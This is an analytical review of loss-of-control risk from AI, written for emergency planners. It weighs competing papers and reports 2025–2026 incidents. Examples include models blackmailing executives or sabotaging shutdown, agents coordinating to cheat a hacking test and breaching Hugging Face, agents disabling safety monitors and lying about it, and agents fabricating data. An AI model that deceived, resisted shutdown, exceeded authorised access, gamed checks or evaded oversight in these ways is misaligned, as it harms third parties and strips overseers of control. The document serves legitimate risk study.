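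The fourth mechanism is deception. In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, an AI system for *Diplomacy*, a strategy game in which players make alliances and often break them. CICERO learned to withhold information about its plans from supposed allies. The danger for human control is that a system might behave well while people are testing it and differently once they stop watching or can no longer intervene. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls this a "treacherous turn". Volkswagen's engineers did something similar when they programmed cars to produce low emissions only in laboratory tests.

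The four mechanisms are most dangerous in combination. Proxy gaming or goal drift gives a system the wrong goal, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this need not be a problem while people have enough power to prevent the harm. Power-seeking could leave people without that power, and deception could keep them from noticing the problem in time to act.

### How competition transfers control

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe is a failure to stop AI races, not a rogue system.

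In a military example from Hendrycks et al. (2023), a leader believes that more autonomous weapons carry a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. The leader may well accept the 10% risk. If a rival makes the same choice, neither side gains an advantage, and the chance that at least one of them loses control rises to 19%, assuming the two risks are independent. With five such countries, the chance is 41%.

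Automation speeds up combat until people cannot follow it, which gives militaries a reason to automate more. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks et al. 2023) compares a possible "flash war" between automated defence systems to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. The market soon recovered, but a flash war could do permanent damage before anyone understood how it had started.

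Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. Ford designed the Pinto in 25 months to compete with foreign cars, and its fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. Boeing hurried an updated airliner into service to keep up with Airbus, and two crashes of that plane killed 346 people. Hendrycks et al. expect similar pressure to lead firms to replace employees with AI, since a company that refused would fall behind, like a clothing maker still using manual looms. This could cause mass unemployment and much greater inequality, and people without work would depend on the owners of AI systems.

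AI systems could also automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 AI systems doing research 100 times faster than people, and think they might produce decades of progress in a few months. At that speed, each system would do 25 years of thinking in three months. Progress would be slower if the systems had to wait for experiments to finish or computers to become available.

The process ends in what the paper calls enfeeblement. People give AI more and more of the work because it is convenient, and they have little reason to learn the skills themselves. Eventually they cannot take the work back, so they lose effective control without anyone having attacked them.

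"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks et al. 2023) describes a process of natural selection among AI systems. Systems differ, developers base new ones on the most successful old ones, and some spread more widely than others. According to the paper, selection is likely to favour "selfish" traits, meaning any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. This definition is broad enough to cover both a system that deceives its operators and one that does a job well enough to replace a worker, so it would also apply to spreadsheet software. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what buyers reward than as a prediction about how AI systems will behave.

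### Where the papers differ

| | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Autonomous systems with undesirable goals, or competition that leads people to hand over control | Malicious use, competition, accidents, or rogue AI |
| Speed | Harm could escalate rapidly once people lose control | From a war lasting moments to dependence that grows over decades |
| Reversibility | Loss of control may be irreversible | The worst outcomes are irreversible, but many of the disasters along the way are not |
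| Misalignment | Central to active loss of control, unnecessary for passive | One of several routes to catastrophe |
| Economic damage | Mostly a result of crime and sabotage by AI | Unemployment, inequality and dependence, largely before people lose control |

The most important difference for a risk register is how the two papers treat economic damage. If an AI system takes over a country's banking computers, the financial loss is part of the emergency, and planners can include it in the impact score. Mass unemployment could happen while every AI system does what its owner wants. It may lead to a loss of control, but it isn't damage from one, so planners who counted it as such would exaggerate the event's impact.

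### The premises

The premise about fast progress has held up well. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about ChaosGPT, an agent built from GPT-4 in 2023 and told to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but it could not hack computers or carry out a long-term plan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in an internal test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised another company's systems. Bengio and colleagues described the AI of their time as having "limited autonomy", a description that no longer fits the leading systems.

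The premise about goals is harder to assess. Rewards are imperfect and training data is incomplete, but a system trained on them might just make mistakes rather than competently pursue a harmful goal. Anyone watching the *CoastRunners* agent could see that it was useless as a racer. The healthcare software is more worrying because it appeared to work. Failures like the boat's are likely to be fixed before a system does anything important, while a subtle flaw in a proxy can remain after the system is widely used.

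An AI system that would benefit from staying on, like the one in the coffee example, will not necessarily work this out, and resisting its operators may not be worth the trouble. Hendrycks and colleagues say that easily achievable goals may give an agent little reason to seek power, and that the dangerous combination is ambitious goals with little supervision. The risk therefore depends partly on which tasks people give to AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes a system's ability to undermine control from its propensity to do so, and a government would need evidence about both.

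Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people might not be able to switch off a dangerous system because there could be too little time, the system could be running a power grid, or its users could resist. These arguments are strongest for systems that people already depend on. An experimental model in a laboratory lacks that protection and would have to escape before it became hard to switch off. The comparison with computer worms is also imperfect, because a worm is a small program that runs on ordinary computers, while a large AI model needs specialised hardware, which is easier to find and disconnect.

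The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* noted that irreversibly losing control of some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". A weak model that nobody could delete might be no worse than a persistent computer virus. Bengio and colleagues explain the step from an uncontrolled system to human extinction less than any other step, and it relies heavily on access to weapons or critical infrastructure.

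An argument with many steps produces very uncertain estimates. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the case for power-seeking AI to three premises, which they call plausible but not certain: there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents; perfectly controlled agents will probably be harder to build than imperfect ones that are still attractive to use; and some of the imperfect ones will seek power over people. A permanent loss of control requires at least two more steps, since the system must succeed and nobody must be able to undo the result. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 33%. Someone who gives each step 50% arrives at 3%. These estimates differ by a factor of about ten, although both people consider every step at least as likely as not. This may partly explain why, as the *International AI Safety Report*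 found in 2025, some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely.

Passive loss of control would add to these figures because it does not require power-seeking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper led by Bengio, argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing existential risk from AI to a negligible level, such as less than 0.001% per century. They consider the present risk much too high but do not estimate it, so readers cannot tell from their paper how large a reduction is needed.

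### AI as a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case against this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread through society about as slowly. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but dispute that more capable systems must end up with more power, by which they mean the ability to change the world around them. They argue that people decide how much power to give a system, and can give very little even to a very capable one.

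"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument about speed on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. If that continues, people will have decades to notice and correct problems.

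The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that how fast a technology spreads depends more on its boldest users than on cautious institutions. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. The group also expects the fastest adoption inside AI companies, where few rules would slow it down and AI could help build its successors. *AI is not normal technology* adds that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI like earlier technologies.

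The reply is persuasive on this point. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would limit unemployment and dependence on AI, which are most of what Hendrycks and colleagues fear from an automated economy. Slow adoption offers much less protection against a system that escapes from the company developing it, since that could happen before the system is used in the wider economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also more optimistic about control. They see many methods between trusting a system completely and having a person approve every action, including audits, automatic circuit breakers, reversible actions, and access only to what a task requires. They argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. One of their own examples counts against this. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed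 two thirds of cases in real hospitals. People eventually discovered the failure, but only after the tool was being used for consequential decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a deceptive system might pass its tests, but regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can also help to detect. The AI Futures Project thinks such controls will work while AI is close to human ability but fail against anything much more intelligent. It compares using them against such an AI to using ordinary computer security against a national intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this argument because they doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Much of the disagreement about control stems from these different forecasts.

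Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem and that regulation has ended many of them. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and did well, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and left the business. The Pinto and Boeing cases do not really contradict this, since people could trace the deaths in both cases to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that market pressure worked badly for social media, whose harms are much harder to attribute. In this respect, gradually handing decisions to AI looks more like social media than like a car crash. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where competitive pressure is greatest, so their objection does not address that part of the competition argument.

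Finally, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. They say nuclear war is different because no amount of observation would settle whether it will happen. The AI Futures Project replied that estimates for nuclear war are also matters of judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also recalled that early in 2020 some people dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

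The asteroid YR4 shows why a speculative risk can deserve official attention, since astronomers had to keep tracking it to learn that it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, and in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned against changing one's mind about AI because of a single product. The same caution applies to alarming incidents. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport thinks that years of stories about AI escaping human control primed commentators to react explosively to the events of July 2026.

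The dispute matters in practice because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict access to the most dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies to stop powerful AI from spreading, since these would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise the danger of concentrated power but are more willing to accept it.

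Members of the two camps later looked for measures both could support. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not autonomously control critical systems. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly advised in 2023 against using AI in critical infrastructure or anywhere else that shutting it down would be extremely costly.

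## AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not set

An active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, happens only when all four of these conditions are met. The system has a goal or tendency that its developers or users did not intend, is capable of acting on it, and has an opportunity to do so, such as a connection to the internet. The people responsible also fail to notice or fail to stop it in time.

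An AI agent that habitually cheats when a task is too hard can end up doing things that nobody asked for, and so take the first step toward loss of control, even if it has no lasting goals of its own. Bengio, Hendrycks and their colleagues worried mostly about systems that do have such goals, but most of the evidence so far concerns habits like cheating.

### Goals and habits that nobody intended

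In the best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional firm and had a harmless business goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it later that day and was having an affair. Nobody suggested that the model use the affair to prevent its replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nevertheless threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

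Lynch and colleagues varied the set-up to find the cause. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the firm's new direction could produce harmful behaviour. When neither was present, no model resorted to blackmail. Instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

These percentages are not estimates of how often an agent at a real firm would blackmail someone, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals and put the compromising information where the models would find it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This is a problem for safety testing in general, since a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

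A simpler experiment in 2025 tested whether models would let themselves be switched off. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of easy maths problems, warned them that a shutdown might come before they had finished, and told them to allow it. In 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown 12 times, o3 7 times and o4-mini once. The models from Google, Anthropic and xAI complied every time. Palisade suspected that training on maths and coding problems had rewarded OpenAI's models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

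METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, looked at cases where models had cheated in its evaluations and found that the models knew users did not want them to cheat (METR, 2025). This is more worrying than if they had misunderstood what users wanted.

Developers can train much of this behaviour away. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research taught two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, and covert actions became about 30 times rarer. But Tangermann's *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* also reports that some serious failures remained and that the models often recognised the tests. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only when the models recognise that they are being tested.

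In ordinary use, serious misbehaviour seems to be rare. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI had automatically checked tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs by March 2026. None triggered the most severe alert. About 1,000, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered a moderate one, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the system. Still, a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time should expect rare behaviour regularly, and an automatic check finds only what its designers thought to look for.

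### The ability to act

An AI system that pursues goals its operators did not set is not very dangerous if it lacks the skills to achieve them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracked the relevant skills in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The best models' success rate on simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute judged that models could not yet copy themselves in the real world, where they would have to complete several such steps in a row without anyone noticing. Some models could also hide their abilities in a test when told to, but the institute did not see any do so unprompted.

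The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise judged that models were not yet capable enough for loss of control in its strict sense, and no incident since has met that definition. But the relevant skills have improved a great deal. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released later in 2026, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

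### The attack on Hugging Face

All four links were present in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and written. Most of what outsiders know about why the agents acted as they did comes from METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

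The test was a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. ExploitGym's developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

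On 8 July an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents came to use this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a method for working out the correct answer to any task, and they could have submitted those answers for full marks. OpenAI had not installed a second check, but some agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that one would disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this nonexistent check.

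The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that data stored there would reveal how the scoring worked. About 700 of them took part, including over 90% of the 533 already established on the message board when the attack began. METR found they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. A few refused. According to OpenAI, some left the message board, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

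In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

The attack largely ended without OpenAI's staff deciding to end it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all 11 main coordinators had stopped. METR thinks an external process killed the agents but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents kept moving through OpenAI's own network until 19 July, when they gained full administrator access to a research cluster and a security alert prompted an investigation.

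OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and started rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but it later found another copy and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI lost control of these agents for about 12 days, counting from 8 July, when they got back onto the internet, to the first containment on 20 July. The company regained control by ordinary means, such as revoking passwords and switching off machines. The incident therefore falls well short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible, but it fits the looser definition by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

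METR's account has some limitations. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the company's safeguards and most events outside 7–13 July, and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They had to rely heavily on AI to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, so their account of the agents' motives may be too charitable.

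### Opportunities and missed warnings

The agents had an unusually good opportunity. Companies remove some safeguards when they test hacking skills so that they can see the most a model can do. These agents also shared an internal service that OpenAI had not designed to keep them apart, and some had the budget to run for days. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

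OpenAI's staff also had several chances to notice this activity. Agents first left notes for one another in May, and by the end of that month one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and its improvised message board. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

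A week later the agents generated so much traffic that the shared service crashed. The security team found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The team took it offline and closed the gaps it knew about, but the leaders responsible for the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or understand why that mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board within about a day.

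The clean-up removed the agents' access but did not change their tendency to seek it. Agents of the same kind, given the same impossible tasks, soon found another way. For emergency planners, one of the more useful lessons of the incident is that stopping an agent and repairing the damage may achieve little if someone then starts the same model on the same task.

OpenAI had software that could read its models' written reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident and knew what to look for. An alert might also have reached someone without leading to action, as the warning of 27 June did.

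### Other incidents in 2026

The breach of an Australian government website was much smaller but went unnoticed for far longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

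OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency didn't see the message for another day and a half. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government's systems had also failed to detect the breach.

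The operator lost control of this agent in the sense that the agent gained access nobody had authorised and no one could intervene. The published timeline places the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. Nobody regained control, because nobody knew about the problem until almost eight weeks later. An agent that did the same thing for longer, or with access to something more important than statistics, might also have gone unnoticed.

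In another incident, OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites, including a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI's statement did not say when the company found out.

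OpenAI then began to publish cases more systematically. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes six that it released on 16 September. During development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. Another system found someone's access key online, used it without permission to look for figures, and invented them when it couldn't find any. A third had the right answer to a question but no source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

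None of the six had significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). Most involved dishonesty or disobedience within a single task, and calling them losses of control would be an overstatement. They show that the first link is fairly common in development, but not how common, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning not to treat them as a measure of frequency. OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" and did not discover them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

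The most troubling cases for the fourth link are two that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October, because the agents interfered with the system meant to catch them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both. Each agent was doing routine engineering work when it considered whether to leave a safety monitor in place, then took an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken it. In the first case, on 3 October, the monitor kept recording problems but stopped alerting anyone. In the second, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, the agent removed the monitor from a program and falsely denied it when the user asked.

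People lost some oversight in these two cases, but they could still have stopped the agents if they had known of a reason to. No automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI responded by updating the software that reviews its agents' actions so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security does not report how long the monitoring was off, but says OpenAI had seen several other cases in which a monitored agent started new work with monitoring turned off.

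Nearly all of the detailed accounts concern OpenAI, but this is partly because OpenAI has published so much. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

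### Misaligned goals, persistence or poor containment

People have explained these incidents in three ways: the agents had misaligned goals, they had acceptable goals but pursued them too stubbornly, or OpenAI failed to contain systems it knew could hack. Each explanation would require a different remedy.

OpenAI initially favoured persistence as the explanation for the models' behaviour. Paubox quotes its July statement that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". This explanation has considerable support. The trouble in July began with agents that had impossible tasks and, in effect, no way to give up. The agent in the Medicare case also had a legitimate research question and kept going after being refused. The agents' attempts to falsify their own records fit this explanation too. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, all of it on a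 small scale. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

But persistence does not explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help other agents. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group. In one case an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". These agents had adopted goals from one another, which is misalignment by any ordinary definition. The cause may be mundane, since OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams and believes the habit spread to situations where it did not belong.

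The October cases are harder to explain as persistence, because removing a safety monitor was hardly essential to copying code. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but the company acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. It plans to test whether the agents simply did not understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid monitoring in particular. One method is to restart an agent many times from the moment of the decision and see what it does. If agents remove monitors much more often than other equally inconvenient code, a benign explanation will be much less plausible.

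Poor containment is a strong explanation for the July incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view, and OpenAI's own timeline supports it. Staff had warnings for six weeks, the monitoring software was not running, and the company restarted the tests without understanding what had gone wrong. With ordinary precautions, the same models would probably have done much less damage.

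Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. This explanation also assumes that systems do not tamper with their containment. In July, agents took control of the service that was supposed to limit their internet access, and in October they weakened the monitoring. An agent with a bad enough habit can therefore create its own opportunity and make itself harder to notice, so the four links are not independent. Multiplying separate estimates of their probabilities gives a figure that is too low.

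The most plausible account combines all three. Training produced agents that rarely gave up and readily helped one another, a badly designed test gave them a reason to cheat, and weak oversight let the cheating grow into an attack on another company. This account does not require an AI system that seeks power or survival for its own sake. A planner writing a scenario for active loss of control does not need to assume one, since the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same with or without such a motive.

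The difference between persisting in a task and having a lasting goal would matter more in a worst case, because persistence in a task should end when the task does. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noticed and decided to wait, and one told the others that the route was closed. A system with a lasting goal of its own would have had a reason to hide and look for another way in. None of the agents in these incidents is known to have behaved like that for long, but the experiments on blackmail and shutdown suggest that under some conditions models can act to avoid being replaced or switched off.

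Investigators could compare these explanations only because the agents wrote out so much of their reasoning, and such evidence may become scarcer. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra relies less on written reasoning than earlier models did and often detects when it is being tested. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company's strategy for dealing with misalignment had "no good substitute" for being able to monitor this reasoning.

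## Control that people give up, including over AI development

People can lose control of an AI system even if it has always followed their instructions. In a passive loss of control, they stop using the control they formally have, usually because the system works faster or better than they can. For example, a benefits office might use an AI system to recommend whether to grant each claim, and require a caseworker to approve every recommendation. If the caseworkers start approving all the recommendations without reading them, they no longer control who gets benefits, even though they can still reject any recommendation.

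### Why people stop checking

Caseworkers may stop checking because they have no time. Annett and Giordano describe this in military operations, where an operator keeps the authority to decide but the pace of events leaves less and less time to think. The AI system has also ranked some options and filtered out others before the operator sees them, so even a careful check covers only part of the decision.

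More time does not help if the material is too long or complex for people to follow. METR's investigators, for example, needed AI to get through the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Software companies regularly face a similar problem. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024 and 75% by April 2026, and engineers increasingly supervise teams of agents. But those figures measure only how much of the code AI writes, and a company could in principle still check all of it.

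Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice more than it deserves. Annett and Giordano argue that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, until its reasoning can outweigh their own. They call the effect measurable but give no measurements. The effect is hard to detect from ordinary records. If the benefits system is right about 99 claims in 100, a caseworker who accepts every recommendation is right 99% of the time. A careful colleague who catches half the errors is right 99.5% of the time, and a manager would hardly notice the difference. To tell the two apart, the office would have to plant some wrong recommendations and see who rejected them.

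Feedback from the same system may not correct the problem. Annett and Giordano worry that commanders will infer the results of an operation from the data that guided it, and so mistake a consistent picture for an accurate one.

Competition gives organisations a reason to drop checks even when their staff are willing to do them, as Hendrycks and colleagues argued. That reason gets stronger as AI speeds up the work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one complex code migration went six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier, according to Semafor, which adds that such comparisons are almost impossible to verify. If a migration used to take 30 days of work and five days of human review, skipping the review would have cut the total time by a seventh. Once the work itself takes five days, skipping the review cuts the total by half.

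The dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues call enfeeblement can make switching off a system too disruptive. A benefits office that has let its experienced caseworkers go cannot switch off its AI system without stopping payments, so it may keep using a system it knows to be faulty. Early signs suggest that companies are employing fewer of the people they would need to work without AI. Semafor cites a Stanford analysis that found employment rates among younger software developers had fallen 20% from their late-2022 peak. The fall may have other causes, and it does not show how well any company would manage without AI. A better test would be to switch a system off for a week and see how much of the work the remaining staff could do.

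### When nobody in a team of agents is responsible

Dividing work among several AI agents can remove checks that a single agent would have made. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did the whole job, while in others a project-manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. All nine agents ran on the same model.

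The task's goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would then be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

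Teams generally accepted more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Operators therefore can't predict how a team will behave on one task from tests of the model alone or of a team on another task.

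Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is strong evidence for the explanation, although runs in which an agent tested the program may have differed in other ways. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

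Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification from the project manager with a designated safety lead, an agent authorized to change any file. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its main tasks force a choice between safety and business goals, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

The remedy also complicates human control. The agents in these teams let problems through because they kept to their assigned tasks, which is usually what operators want. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked Hugging Face by going far beyond theirs. An agent with authority over a whole project needs closer supervision than one confined to a single part. Because the safety lead is also an AI agent, it may make the program safer without giving people more control over the program.

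### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole society. They call the result "gradual disempowerment" and contrast it with a sudden AI takeover. They first explain why economies, cultures and states have served human interests as well as they have. People have some explicit control over these systems, for instance through votes and purchases. They also have influence because the systems cannot function without them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them.

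Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system seeking power. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, and that reason disappears if AI can do the work better and more cheaply. Companies replace workers and then managers, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and officials rely on AI to draft and apply the law. Any company or country that keeps people involved for the people's sake falls behind those that don't. Losses in one area also make losses in another more likely, because people with less money have less political influence to protect their incomes.

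The main reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. Wages may disappear, but the income from AI would go to its owners, who are human. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. People with money also decide which films and news are worth making. The paper also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were honest with them, since they would know what was happening and be few enough to reach an agreement. Its guess is that the disempowerment of all humans without misalignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

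Another objection in the reply is that handing over decisions may not be bad, because well-aligned AI might govern better than people do and refusing its help could be a serious mistake. A slow process would also give people time to understand the problem and respond to it with AI's help.

The point about ownership is persuasive against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it gives a government little reason not to prepare. If a few hundred owners and officials control everything, a country's other citizens have still lost control. The point about time is weaker. Governments have understood climate change for decades without doing enough to stop it, and dependence on AI makes a late response harder than an early one. The author, who calls the piece rough notes, also sketches a version of the argument that seemed more convincing than expected, in which many companies sell slightly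 misaligned AI that flatters its users, and most users prefer it to a system that would warn them of what they are losing.

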